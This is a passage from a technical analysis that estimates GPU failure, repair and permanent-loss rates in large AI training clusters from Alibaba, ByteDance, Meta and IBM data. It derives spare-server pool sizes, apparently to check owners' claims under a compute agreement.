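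Customers' code is another possible explanation. Alibaba rents its clusters to many customers, and Dong and colleagues blame many failures on unoptimized models or incorrect use of the equipment. ByteDance and Meta trained their own models in the jobs discussed here. But GPU execution errors, CUDA errors and driver errors, the categories that bad code would most obviously affect, make up only 17.6 percent of the total. Without them, Alibaba's rate would still be 9 to 22.

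New equipment could explain a temporary peak. At one Alibaba cluster, technicians installed the servers and cables while the data center was still under construction, and dust got into the optical connections. Links failed at 10 to 20 times the normal rate until staff had cleaned the connections repeatedly. Dong and colleagues don't say how old the cluster with the 100 to 230 weekly failures was, so we can't tell how much new equipment contributed. Optical modules and fibers caused only 6.7 percent of failures overall.

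The best explanation for Alibaba's ticket data is probably that the cluster has more than 10,000 GPUs and the ticket system records many faults that never stop a job. The data do not imply that Alibaba's GPUs are much worse than Meta's.

### The 200-day H100

Dong and colleagues put the mean time to failure at about 400 days for an A100 and 200 days for an H100. The Llama 3 record works out to one GPU-attributed interruption per 3,300 to 3,600 GPU-days, depending on which of Meta's two GPU totals one uses. Meta's H100s therefore ran 16 to 18 times as long between such interruptions as the 200-day figure implies.

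Alibaba's own tickets provide a test. In a cluster of 10,000 H100s that fail every 200 days:

10,000 ÷ 200 × 7 = 350 GPU failures per week

The tickets show 100 to 230 critical failures of all kinds per week, of which about 46 to 105 would be GPU-related. The 200-day figure predicts three to eight times as many GPU failures as Alibaba recorded. If the cluster had A100s, the 400-day figure would predict 175 a week, still more than Alibaba recorded. The ticket counts imply that the average GPU ran for about 670 to 1,500 days between failures, or roughly two to four years.

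Rounding can't explain both of Alibaba's figures. A larger cluster would bring the ticket rate closer to Meta's but make the 200-day figure even less plausible. The cluster would need to have had only 1,300 to 3,000 GPUs to match the 200-day figure, which would put its ticket rate even further from Meta's.

The lifetimes might count minor errors that never lead to a ticket. They could also result from a statistical mistake that is easy to make with new equipment. Suppose a company has had 10,000 GPUs for one year and 1,000 have failed, spread evenly over the year. The average age of the failed GPUs is six months, but the mean time between failures is 10,000 GPU-years divided by 1,000, or ten years. Averaging only the GPUs that have already failed leaves out the 9,000 that haven't, and the result can never exceed the age of the fleet. This mistake would also make a newer model such as the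 H100 look worse than an older one. This is speculation, since Dong and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the figures.

Some independent evidence suggests that H100s have more trouble than A100s. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites research in which the time between memory errors was 3.2 times shorter on the H100. Meta's records don't show a clear difference between the two models, because its A100 clusters had both the highest and nearly the lowest failure rates.

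*TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with many Alibaba authors, uses failure times from Meta instead of the 200-day figure to estimate how much computing a faster recovery method would save. Lao and colleagues assume a failure every three hours at about 8,000 GPUs. With a 200-day lifetime, GPU failures alone would stop such a job every 36 minutes. They cite Dong and colleagues on the two GPU models but reverse the comparison, writing that the H100 lasts twice as long as the A100.

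### Alibaba's 2026 fleet data

A much larger Alibaba record appeared in July 2026, but it has little on failures. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes six months of activity on 155,410 GPUs in 37,707 servers, but reports neither a failure rate nor the share of servers in repair. The data also exclude the initial training of very large models, which Alibaba runs on separate clusters. Even a failure rate per 1,000 servers from this fleet would not be comparable with the others, because its servers average only about four GPUs each.

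The data suggest a loose upper limit on how much of the fleet was out of service. Jobs occupied 93 percent of its GPU capacity on average, so if "capacity" includes servers in repair, at most 7 percent was out of service on average. The true share must be lower, because many healthy GPUs were also idle. Some, for example, were in servers without enough free processor cores or were too scattered for a large job. Li and colleagues have published the underlying data, including measurements from individual machines over time, so it may be possible to estimate how many servers disappeared and came back.

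Li and colleagues also show that reserved GPUs can run other jobs until they are needed. Alibaba's internal customers reserve more GPUs than they usually need, to cope with peaks in demand and with failures. The company pays them a rebate for temporarily releasing the surplus, and other jobs use about 90 percent of the released GPU time. When the original customer wants the GPUs back, the other job vacates them within 13 seconds on average. These GPUs are reserved capacity rather than hardware spares, but the same method would work for a pool of hot spares.

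### Rates for estimating the spare pool

A spare pool has to replace servers removed from the cluster, so the ByteDance removals are the most useful of these figures. The last two columns apply each rate to a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers.

| Record | Events counted | Per 1,000 servers per day | Per day, 100,000 GPUs | Use in an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, two jobs | Incidents that removed servers | 1.3–2.2 | 17–28 | Yes, as the base rate |
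| ByteDance, two jobs | Servers removed, with groups of eight | 2.3–4.0 | 29–50 | Yes, if the operator removes whole groups |
| Alibaba, weekly tickets | Critical failures, at 10,000 GPUs | 11–26 | 140–330 | Only as an extreme case |
| Alibaba, 200-day H100 | GPU failures, not defined further | 40 | 500 | No |
| ByteDance, 778,135 jobs | Incidents of every kind | Unknown | Unknown | No |

The higher ByteDance range rests on an assumed group size and includes many healthy servers that need testing but no new parts. Giving all of these servers the repair time of a broken one would make the estimated pool too large. ByteRobust itself sets its number of standbys from the past failure rate of individual machines.

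Alibaba found that 1 to 2 percent of servers fail their final check, which suggests that a similar share of a supposedly healthy spare pool may not work when the operator needs it. Allowing for this adds only one or two servers to a pool of 100. The choice of failure rate affects the pool size far more. An owner of 100,000 GPUs who relied on the 200-day figure could claim to need 500 replacements a day, 10 to 30 times what ByteDance's removals would support.

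## Finding how many failed accelerators leave service, and for how long

A failed accelerator may be back in service within minutes, spend days or weeks in repair, or never return. Operators need spares to cover for accelerators in repair and new chips to replace those they scrap. ByteDance's records show 1.3 to 2.2 incidents with removals per 1,000 servers per day. Estimating how many machines are out of service at once also requires a repair time, for which there is much less evidence.

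### Failures that a restart fixes

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a paper on faster recovery for training jobs, sorts failures by whether the hardware is still usable. In a restartable failure, which the paper calls "hardware-operable", the training software crashes or hangs, but the job can resume on the same GPUs. A fatal failure requires a reset, repair or replacement first. A brief network outage is usually restartable, and so is a memory error that the GPU confines. The program using that memory stops and the driver blocks off the bad section, but a new program can use the rest.

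Kim and colleagues cite two very different figures for the share of failures that a restart can resolve. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 ByteDance jobs, each on at least 9,600 GPUs. In a study with 256 GPUs, restarts could resolve 73 percent.

Much of the gap comes from what the operator tries first. Wan and colleagues explain that ByteRobust, ByteDance's recovery software, immediately removes any server that its monitoring clearly identifies as faulty, which resolved 32.5 percent of failures. Otherwise it usually runs tests, and restarts the job on the same servers only if they all pass. Some of the removed servers might have worked after a restart, which ByteRobust never tried, so restarts might have been able to fix more than the 22.7 percent of failures they did fix. ByteDance has good reason to be cautious, because losing ten minutes on 9,600 GPUs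 wastes 1,600 GPU-hours.

The 73 percent is the share of errors on Alibaba's cloud that He, Li and colleagues (2024) class as transient in *Unicron*, meaning that a restart typically clears them. In their 256-GPU example, a restart takes 68 minutes, including up to 30 minutes before the software detects that communication has stopped. A failed attempt therefore wastes about 290 GPU-hours, much less than it would at ByteDance.

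He and colleagues also appear to count many more small failures. They report one to seven failures a week in a typical group of 128 GPUs:

128 ÷ 8 × 7 = 112 server-days per week

1 ÷ 112 × 1,000 = 9 failures per 1,000 servers per day

7 ÷ 112 × 1,000 = 63

These rates are roughly 2 to 16 times the Llama 3 rate. If the extra events are mostly minor, we would expect a large share of events to be restartable.

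The other 27 percent of errors don't necessarily all lead to removals. He and colleagues add that hardware faults require staff to take a server out of the job "in 37% of cases". That 37 percent and the 73 percent of errors that are transient add up to 110, so they can't be separate shares of all errors. If the 37 percent applies only to the errors that aren't transient, about 10 percent of all errors lead to a removal. The study is a poor basis for a removal rate because its wording is ambiguous.

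ByteDance's breakdown is more useful. Restarts and code rollbacks resolved 31.9 percent of failures without removing a server. Immediate removals, together with a replay test that finds silently faulty machines, resolved 33.8 percent. Wan and colleagues don't break down the remaining 34.3 percent, so between 34 and 68 percent of failures led to removals. Meta's two large runs had 2.3 to 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, and the same shares would give 0.8 to 2.6 removals per 1,000 servers per day. The rate from ByteDance's jobs, 1.3 to 2.2, is within that range.

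The small B200 cluster that Lablup describes points the same way. Ten of its 17 failures produced a GPU error code. Two of the ten were confined memory errors, for which restarting the session was enough, and the other eight called for a GPU reset or a server reboot. Lablup's policy is to isolate the server in those eight cases and move the job to a spare:

8 ÷ (63 × 55) × 1,000 = 2.3 removals per 1,000 servers per day

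A reset or reboot takes minutes, however, so some of these servers could have been available again almost at once. The number of spares needed depends on how long servers are away as well as how often they are removed.

### Servers that keep failing

In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, seven servers caused 37 interruptions through data corruption and numerical errors, an average of more than five each. An owner who claimed a replacement for every one of these interruptions would request about five times as many as needed.

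These faults also take a long time to find. Salpekar and colleagues report investigations lasting several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a 2-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped to enormous values. Engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

Meta's research clusters had the same problem on a larger scale. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes "lemon" servers, which repeatedly cause jobs to fail even though ordinary health checks and repairs don't catch them. To find them, Meta combined signals such as the number of repair tickets, the number of different GPU error codes, and how often a server had caused a job to fail. It identified 24 lemons on RSC-1 (1.2 percent of the cluster) and 16 on RSC-2 (1.7 percent).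 After Meta began isolating and replacing them, the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs fell from 14 to 4 percent.

Kokolis and colleagues attribute only 28.2 percent of the lemon servers' faults to GPUs, 20.5 percent to main memory and 15.4 percent to PCIe, with the rest spread over network cards, power supplies, firmware and other causes. These percentages fit a total of 39 faults, 11 of them in GPUs. The 40 servers held 320 GPUs, so if each GPU fault involved one GPU, about 309 were sound. An owner who retired all 40 servers and counted every GPU in them as lost would overstate the loss by a factor of almost 30.

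Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Operators repeatedly excluded at least two of these three because they were slow. A slow server may produce no error code, so someone checking only the error logs might find no reason for its removal.

Accelerators often fail again after repair because tests miss some faults. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the detection rate of standard offline tests at about 70 percent in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, a study of silent data corruption at ByteDance. They ran a small training program 50 times on a GPU already known to be faulty, and only one run went wrong.

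If tests wrongly pass a faulty server with probability *f*, and it then fails again, the expected number of removals for one fault is:

1 + *f* + *f*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *f*)

A faulty GPU is removed 1.4 times on average if tests miss the fault 30 percent of the time, and 2.5 times if they miss it 60 percent of the time, roughly the share that Zheng and colleagues found. The formula assumes that every test has the same chance of finding the fault. This is too optimistic for GPUs that pass every general test, which will keep going back into service and being removed until someone notices the pattern. ByteDance's removal rates already include these repeats, so multiplying them by this factor would count the repeats twice.

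### Accelerators that never return

The best count of permanently faulty chips also comes from Lei and colleagues. Their software checks calculations during training, and it found 13 GPUs that silently produced wrong results in 35 million GPU-hours:

35,000,000 ÷ 8,760 = 3,995 GPU-years

13 ÷ 3,995 = 0.33 percent of GPUs per year

With only 13 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent. The software recorded 18 incidents, all from faults that recurred on the same devices. At a rate of 0.33 percent, an owner of 100,000 GPUs would find almost one such chip a day.

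If each of Meta's seven servers had one bad GPU, the 32,000-GPU run lost GPUs to this type of fault at a lower rate, about 0.1 percent per year. Part of the difference probably comes from how faults were detected. Lei and colleagues found that most incidents triggered no alarm in the training software, whereas Meta's count includes only faults that interrupted the job.

Memory faults add to the loss. Many GPUs can replace degraded rows of memory with spare ones, which is called row remapping. If remapping fails, the GPU has probably run out of usable spare rows and needs replacing. Kokolis and colleagues attribute 1.1 job failures per million GPU-hours to failed remaps on RSC-1 and 0.57 on RSC-2, equivalent to 1.0 and 0.5 percent of GPUs per year. These figures could count a GPU more than once, but Meta removes a server as soon as a check detects a failed remap, which should limit this.

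Adding memory and silent faults gives 0.8 to 1.3 percent per year. This total leaves out some GPUs that fail in other ways. On RSC-1, for example, job failures in which a GPU disappeared from its server would add 0.7 percentage points if every such GPU were dead, but driver problems or overheating can also make a GPU disappear. Kokolis and colleagues report only the ratio of GPU replacements on the two clusters, so their data can't confirm the total.

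IBM has a monthly hardware failure rate that is easy to misread as a rate of lost chips. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that about 2 percent of hosts in IBM's Vela cluster crashed per month over two years, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case. A host here is a server with eight GPUs:

20 ÷ 30 = 0.7 crashes per 1,000 servers per day, on average

50 ÷ 30 = 1.7 in the worst case

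The average is below ByteDance's removal rate, as one would expect, because IBM counts a GPU fault that doesn't crash the host separately.

IBM's crash rate suggests an upper limit for permanent GPU loss. At 2 percent a month, IBM has 24 crashes per 100 servers a year. If each crash destroyed one of a server's eight GPUs, IBM would lose 3 percent of its GPUs a year. The real figure should be lower, because some crashes come from main memory and repairs can save many of the GPUs involved. The 3 percent limit is a third of the 9 percent that Tom's Hardware calculated from the Llama 3 interruptions.

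Accelerators returned to the manufacturer may go back into service. IBM names the baseboard that holds all eight GPUs as a primary source of crashes. If the manufacturer took back the whole board after every crash, 24 percent of IBM's GPUs would leave the site each year, most of them probably in working order. A treaty would therefore need to count returned chips separately from destroyed ones. Otherwise an owner could report a large loss while the manufacturer repaired the same chips and put them back into use.

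### New chips, old chips and bad batches

A constant annual loss rate is a simplification. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026), a study of GPU faults with several NVIDIA co-authors, lists three origins of permanent faults: manufacturing defects that tests missed, weak spots that fail under stress early in a chip's working life, and wear as transistors and wiring degrade.

Engineers often draw hardware's failure rate over time as a "bathtub" curve, which starts high, levels off, and rises again with age. Pattabiraman and colleagues argue that this curve fits modern hardware less well than it used to. Chips have become so complex that factory tests miss more defects, and lasting faults now also appear in the middle of a server's life. A cluster that had few failures in its first year may therefore still contain bad chips.

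New models can also fail differently from old ones. The H100's rate of memory errors was 3.2 times the A100's, and part of the difference may come from its larger memory. Kim and colleagues note that the H100s in that comparison had 96 gigabytes, 2.4 times the A100s' 40. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was only about a third higher. Newer accelerators with still more memory may have more such errors, though better confinement would also make more of them recoverable by a restart. A 1 percent loss rate based mainly on A100 memory faults could therefore be too low for later chips.

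A defective batch is harder to plan for. Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators, and 10,000 of them share a manufacturing defect that destroys a fifth of those within a year. That alone removes 2 percent of the stock, twice the total loss the owner might have expected. Spares from the same delivery would probably have the same defect. The usual assumption that failures are independent would be wrong here, and a pool sized for ordinary failures could run out. An agreement could allow a temporary exception if the owner shows the serial numbers and the common fault. A permanent allowance for an event that may never happen would instead leave many working chips idle or available for other uses.

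### How long repairs take

Many repairs need no technician. IBM found that resetting a slow PCIe link, usually by rebooting, fixed the problem at least 95 percent of the time. In the cluster simulator AIReSim, Pattabiraman and colleagues use example values of 30 minutes for automated testing and repair and three days for manual repair. They say these values are illustrative and don't reflect the settings of a real cluster.

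Thirty minutes is too short for faults that appear only occasionally. Lei and colleagues say that finding one silently faulty GPU with offline tests takes more than eight hours, and CoreWeave's full sequence of checks takes roughly 48 hours. Half a day to two days out of service is therefore a reasonable range for servers that need only tests and automated fixes.

Three days is plausible for manual repair. Salpekar and colleagues' investigations took up to several days, as did the ByteDance stress tests described earlier. A shortage of technicians or parts would make repairs take longer.

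The time taken by manufacturer returns is the least certain. IBM's own staff replace faulty memory modules, and the server returns to service relatively quickly. When the GPU baseboard or the connection between GPUs fails, the vendor usually fixes or replaces the system, but IBM doesn't say how long this takes. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers as a buffer, enough to replace five months of average crashes even if no crashed server came back. The return times of one, three and six weeks used below are assumptions. One week might be achievable if the manufacturer ships the replacement before it receives the broken part, as NVIDIA sometimes does.

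The average repair time is the sum of each route's share of removals multiplied by its duration.

| Route | Low case | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and automated fixes | 70% × 0.5 days | 60% × 1 day | 50% × 2 days |
| Manual repair on site | 25% × 2 days | 30% × 3 days | 35% × 7 days |
| Return to manufacturer | 5% × 7 days | 10% × 21 days | 15% × 42 days |
| **Average repair time** | **1.2 days** | **3.6 days** | **9.8 days** |

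All the shares are assumptions. The manufacturer's shares are set to agree roughly with the evidence on permanent loss. In the central case, with 1.8 removals per 1,000 servers per day:

1.8 × 365 × 10% = 66 servers sent back per 1,000 per year

66 ÷ 8,000 = 0.8 percent of GPUs per year, if each server has one bad GPU

Returns to the manufacturer account for 2.1 of the 3.6 days of average repair time in the central case. An owner can avoid most of that wait by keeping spare parts in storage. A technician then replaces the faulty GPU within three days and sends only that GPU to the manufacturer, which cuts the average repair time to 1.8 days. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, this leaves 47 single GPUs in transit instead of 47 whole servers, containing 378 GPUs, waiting for parts. The saving disappears if the GPUs are on a shared board and the owner has to send back all eight.

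Export controls could leave Chinese owners of restricted NVIDIA chips with no access to the manufacturer. If such an owner relied on independent workshops, and the hardest 10 percent of repairs took 90 days, the average repair time would be 10.5 days, almost three times the central value. Both the 90 days and the assumption that the workshops succeed are guesses.

The owner could also use broken servers for parts. Eight servers with one bad GPU each contain enough good GPUs to fill seven, if technicians can move them individually. Repair times would stay close to those of an owner with parts in storage, but the stock would shrink by about 0.8 percent a year, or 4 percent over five years. A single repair allowance for all parties would therefore suit some much better than others. An owner without warranty service needs either more time for repairs or permission to buy replacements.

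### Values for the estimate

| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers removed per 1,000 per day | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | Low: ByteDance's dense-model job. Central: rounded midpoint of ByteDance's two incident rates. High: ByteDance's mixture-of-experts job, assuming that group removals take eight servers |
| Average repair time, in days | 1.2 | 3.6 | 9.8 | Test times draw on Lei and colleagues and CoreWeave; the three-day manual repair is an illustrative value from Pattabiraman and colleagues; the other manual times, all return times and all shares are assumptions |
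| Accelerators permanently lost per year | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | Low: silent faults only, from Lei and colleagues. Central: silent faults plus the memory faults in Kokolis and colleagues, rounded. High: IBM's average crash rate, assuming one destroyed GPU per crash |

Under the group-size assumption, about 44 percent of the servers counted in the high removal rate were healthy, so the high case assumes that half of removals need only tests.

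Repair time is the least certain of the three inputs. Its high value is eight times its low one, while the removal rate varies by a factor of three. The most important part of repair time, the manufacturer's return time, is an assumption with no source. Inspectors could replace it with data fairly easily, because every return has a shipping date and a delivery date.

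## Calculating how many spares a cluster needs

An operator can calculate how many servers are out of service on a typical day from the removal rate and the average repair time. The cluster needs more spares than that because more servers are out on some days. The calculation in this section is for ordinary eight-GPU servers and needs adjusting for racks that join 72 GPUs.

### From the average to a pool

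The average number of absent servers is:

servers at work × removals per server per day × repair time in days

Take a cluster the size of Llama 3's, with 2,048 servers, 2.3 removals per 1,000 servers per day, and one day in repair:

2,048 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 1 = 4.7 servers absent, on average

An operator with five spares would cover the average but would still run short a third of the time. To choose a better number, we need to know how far the daily count strays from the average. If removals happen independently at a steady rate, and no server has to queue for a technician, the number absent follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of *m*, the probability that exactly *k* servers are absent is:

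P(*k*) = *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) ÷ *k*!

Repair times can vary without changing this result. A mixture of one-day repairs and three-week returns gives the same distribution as repairs that all take the average time.

The pool is a high percentile of this distribution. The 99th percentile is the smallest number of spares that is enough at least 99 percent of the time, and it is roughly *m* + 2.3√*m*. For the 99.9th percentile, the multiplier is 3.1. In the example:

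4.7 + 2.3 × √4.7 = 9.7, or 10 spares

Ten spares are 0.5 percent of the cluster. The approximation is slightly low when few servers are absent. For example, it gives 12 for the 99.9th percentile, but the exact answer is 13.

| Spares for 2,048 servers | Share of time the cluster is short | Time short per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 122 days |
| 7 | 10% | 38 days |
| 10 | 0.9% | 3.3 days |
| 13 | 0.04% | 3.4 hours |

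The right percentile depends on how much computing time a shortage would waste. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, compares a job that can switch to a ready spare with one that has to wait for a repair. For a job on 4,096 GPUs, a one-hour repair loses 8 GPU-hours if a spare is ready, because only the failed server is out of use, and 4,096 if the whole job has to wait.

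This makes the last few spares worth buying. Going from 10 spares to 13 in the example ties up three servers all year, or 1,095 server-days. If the job can't run with fewer than 2,048 servers, the three extra spares save about 6,600 server-days of waiting. A fourteenth spare would save only about 200 server-days and tie up 365. An operator with a single large job and nowhere to borrow servers therefore has good reason to choose the 99.9th percentile over the 99th.

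### Counting each server once

The spare pool in the example holds ten servers only when none are in repair. The owner has 2,058 servers in all. On an average day, 2,048 are in use, about five are in repair and about five are ready as spares.

The pool of 10 already covers the 4.7 servers in repair, so the owner needs 10 extra servers in total, not 14.7. An owner with five servers in repair and ten ready spares has five more servers than the calculation supports.

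At the central estimate of 1 percent a year, an owner of 100,000 accelerators permanently loses about 1,000 annually. If the manufacturer replaces each one, the owner needs no additional spares, because the repair time already includes the wait for a replacement. An owner who can't get replacements would have to stock about 1,000 additional spares for every year it wanted to keep the cluster at full size.

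### Larger pools need a smaller percentage

For 12,500 servers, or 100,000 GPUs, the same removal rate and repair time give:

12,500 × 2.3 ÷ 1,000 × 1 = 28.8 servers absent, on average

28.8 + 2.3 × √28.8 = 41.1, or 42 spares

The exact 99th percentile is also 42, which is 0.34 percent of the cluster, compared with 0.5 percent for 2,048 servers. The share is smaller because the average grows in proportion to the cluster, while the safety margin grows only with the square root of the average. Six separate clusters of 2,048 servers would need 60 spares in total, even though they have slightly fewer servers than the large cluster.

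Small clusters need a much larger share of spares. Lablup's cluster has three spares for 60 working servers, or 5 percent. At Lablup's removal rate of 2.3 and the central repair time of 3.6 days, the average number of servers absent is only 0.5, but the 99th percentile is three, so the pool is the right size by this calculation. It leaves little room for persistent problems, though. Operators repeatedly excluded the same few servers from jobs, and setting aside the three worst at the same time would have used every spare.

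Sharing a pool of spares reduces the number needed only if any spare can replace any server the pool covers. A spare in another city can't join a training job within minutes, and an H100 server usually can't replace a failed one in a B200 cluster. An owner with several sites and GPU models therefore has several pools, each with its own margin.

### Results for low, central and high inputs

The next table uses the removal rates and repair times derived earlier from ByteDance's records and from assumptions about repairs. Each pool size is the exact 99th percentile.

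| Inputs | Removals per 1,000 servers per day | Repair time | Average absent, 2,048 servers | Pool, 2,048 servers | Average absent, 12,500 servers | Pool, 12,500 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.3 | 1.2 days | 3.2 | 8 (0.4%) | 19.5 | 30 (0.2%) |
| Central | 1.8 | 3.6 days | 13.3 | 22 (1.1%) | 81 | 103 (0.8%) |
| High | 4.0 | 9.8 days | 80 | 102 (5.0%) | 490 | 542 (4.3%) |

For 12,500 servers, using the stricter 99.9th percentile would raise the three pools only slightly, to 34, 110 and 560. The inputs matter far more, since the high pool is 18 times the low one at the original percentile.

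The formula multiplies the removal rate by the repair time, so doubling either one doubles the average number of servers absent. In practice, repair time makes more difference because it is less certain. For a cluster of 12,500 servers at the central removal rate, going from the low repair time to the high one raises the spare pool from 40 servers to 256. At the central repair time, going from the low removal rate to the high one raises it from 77 to 212.

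An owner can also shorten repairs by stocking single GPUs, which cuts the central estimate of repair time given earlier from 3.6 days to 1.8. For 12,500 servers, that reduces the pool of spare servers from 103 to 56. The owner would also need about 64 loose GPUs to cover those in transit to and from the manufacturer. Including these, the total falls from 824 spare GPUs to 512. A limit that counted only complete servers would miss the loose GPUs.

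### ByteRobust's rule

ByteDance sizes its standby pool in almost the same way. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteRobust estimates each machine's daily failure rate from past data, calculates how many machines might fail on the same day, and keeps enough standbys ready to cover the 99th percentile of that number. It uses a binomial distribution, which is almost identical to the Poisson for large clusters. The calculation assumes that machines fail independently, which Wan and colleagues justify by observing that most failures affect a single machine and that simultaneous failures are extremely rare.

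| Servers in the job | Standbys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 256 | 2 | 0.8% |
| 512 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 1,024 | 4 | 0.4% |

These four results imply a rate of about 1.2 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At fewer than 1.16, one standby would be enough for 128 servers, and at more than 1.25, the job on 1,024 servers would need five. The rate is just below the 1.3 removals per 1,000 servers per day in ByteDance's dense-model job. The two rates differ more per GPU, because each server in this test held 16 L20 GPUs, a less powerful model, instead of eight Hopper GPUs.

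ByteRobust's rule covers one day of failures, which amounts to assuming that repairs take one day. This works for ByteDance because ByteRobust prepares another machine from the rest of the platform when a standby joins the job. At the central repair time of 3.6 days, a cluster of 1,024 servers without that supply would need ten spares instead of four.

An owner could use the one-day rule to decide how many of its spares should be hot. If staff can install and test a cold spare within a day, the hot spares only have to cover one day of removals. At the central removal rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would need 34 hot spares and could keep the others in storage.

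Each ByteRobust standby checks its own hardware, installs the software the job needs, and then goes into a low-power sleep. It does no other work while it waits.

### Two other estimates

Pattabiraman and colleagues used their AIReSim simulator to find the best pool size for a job that needs 4,096 servers. They tried 16, 32, 64 and 96 extra servers and found no need for a pool larger than 4,160, which is 64 extra, or 1.6 percent. (They describe this as 32 extra servers, but 4,160 is 64 more than 4,096.) Adding servers up to that point shortened training only slightly.

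The simulation's inputs are hypothetical, and its assumed failure rates are quite pessimistic. An ordinary server fails once in 100 days, and the 15 percent of servers that are "bad" have additional failures at five times that rate. This gives about 17 failures per 1,000 servers per day at the start, falling towards 10 as repairs turn bad servers into good ones. The Llama 3 run had 3.8 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. However, the simulation also assumes fast repairs, with automated repair taking two hours and manual repair two days. The average is about half a day if a fifth of failed servers need a technician.

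The pool formula gives about 30 to 50 spares for these inputs. This fits the simulation, in which 32 extra servers were slightly too few and 64 were enough. The simulated job could also take over another 200 servers from other work after a wait of about 20 minutes. A shortage of spares therefore caused little delay, which partly explains why the size of the pool made so little difference. Together, the 64 spares and those 200 servers made 264 extra servers, or 6.4 percent extra capacity.

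Epoch AI made a simpler estimate for a cluster of one million GPUs in 125,000 servers. Assuming 20 failures an hour and one day to replace each server, it estimated a buffer of 480 servers, or 0.38 percent. But 480 is the average number absent, so this buffer would run short about half the time. Covering absences 99 percent of the time would take 532 servers. Epoch AI's estimate is raised by its failure rate, which counts all Llama 3 interruptions and is about twice the central removal rate, but lowered by the one-day replacement time and the lack of a safety margin. With the central inputs, an average of 810 servers would be absent, or 0.65 percent.

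### Why reported figures are larger

Cloud providers report keeping more spares than the central estimate suggests. According to Nanos and colleagues, leading providers that have run clusters of more than 4,000 GPUs for multiple customers keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers in reserve for quick replacements. This range is based on what providers told them and is not broken down by cluster or cause.

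Cluster size and slow repairs could account for the whole range. A cluster of 4,000 GPUs has 500 servers. It needs eight spares (1.6 percent) with the central inputs and 31 (6.2 percent) with the high inputs. A provider that runs many clusters of this size and can't share spares between them would need these percentages across its fleet. An owner with 12,500 servers in one place would have a harder time justifying them, unless its repairs were also slow.

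Providers also have commercial reasons to keep extra servers. Some promise customers that a replacement will be available, and breaking that promise can cost more than keeping a server idle. Customers may also keep their own spares. In an example by Nanos and colleagues, a customer renting 5,184 GPUs leaves 32 of them (0.62 percent) idle to take over from failed ones. These are separate from the provider's spares, so the total reserve includes both.

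Google Cloud gives a much higher figure for a different kind of buffer. It warns that companies "can end up needing to buy 10-20% more hardware" to reach a certain level of performance and goodput, the amount of useful work completed per unit of time. An owner with a deadline can use more GPUs to make up for the time lost to interruptions. A cluster that does useful work 91 percent of the time needs 10 percent more hardware to finish on schedule, and one that does useful work 83 percent of the time needs 20 percent more.

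Estimates of lost time are in a similar range to Google Cloud's 10 to 20 percent. Nanos and colleagues put the cost of lost time in a large training run at about 6, 11 or 21 percent, depending on the type of provider and how the job recovers from failures. But the GPUs that make up for lost time run all day alongside the others, so they are part of the training cluster and not spares. Google Cloud also doesn't explain where its figure comes from, and it wants customers to pay it to solve the problem it describes.

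The same confusion may affect a university study, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), which found a need for 5 to 20 percent more GPUs. The study analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and then simulated a one-month training job on 800 GPUs with a 1 percent chance of a GPU failure per hour. The job needed 160 extra GPUs when recovery took 40 minutes, but only 40 extra GPUs when recovery took five minutes.

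Those numbers are too large to be replacements for absent GPUs. Even if the 1 percent chance applied to each GPU separately, the calculation would be:

800 × 1% × 40 ÷ 60 = 5.3 GPUs absent, on average

The 99th percentile is 11 GPUs, or 1.4 percent, compared with the 160 in the simulation. The other 149 probably make up for time the whole job loses during recovery. The study's failure rate is also far higher than those of the large training clusters, partly because Cui and colleagues assume that every GPU error interrupts a server. They calculate that a Delta server runs for 67 hours between errors and then needs 0.3 hours to recover. ByteDance's removal rates imply roughly eight months to two years between removals.

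An owner of 100,000 GPUs who treated Google Cloud's upper figure as a spares requirement would claim to need 20,000 spares. The central estimate is 824, and the high estimate is 4,336.

### When failures are not independent

The Poisson calculation can badly underestimate the number of spares needed if one cause removes many servers at once. Meta had to plan for this in its general data centers long before it built its largest AI clusters. *RAS* (Newell, Skarlatos and colleagues, 2021) describes Meta's system, which kept two buffers. One was 2 percent of a region's servers and covered random failures of single servers or rack switches. The other was about 4 percent and covered correlated failures, in which many servers lose power, cooling or their network connection together.

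Few of those buffer servers were replacing broken hardware, since only 0.1 percent of Meta's fleet was in hardware repair at any time. Unplanned outages of all kinds usually took out less than 0.5 percent of a region's capacity but could take out more than 3 percent. The buffer for correlated failures had to be large enough to replace every server powered by one main switchboard, which could be thousands of servers. The same buffer also covered planned maintenance, and when the servers weren't needed for either purpose, Meta lent them to other work, including machine-learning training.

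Newell and colleagues write that a region has about one switchboard failure a month, but also that about 2 percent of switchboards are affected in a year. These rates are hard to reconcile because, for a region with 36 switchboards like the one in their example, the second would mean less than one failure a year.

A training cluster has much less reason to keep such a buffer, even at the higher rate. Suppose that one switchboard supplies 2,000 of a cluster's 12,500 servers, and that it fails once a month for a full day. If the job waits each time, the cluster loses:

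12,500 × 12 = 150,000 server-days per year

Keeping 2,000 spares behind another switchboard would tie up:

2,000 × 365 = 730,000 server-days per year

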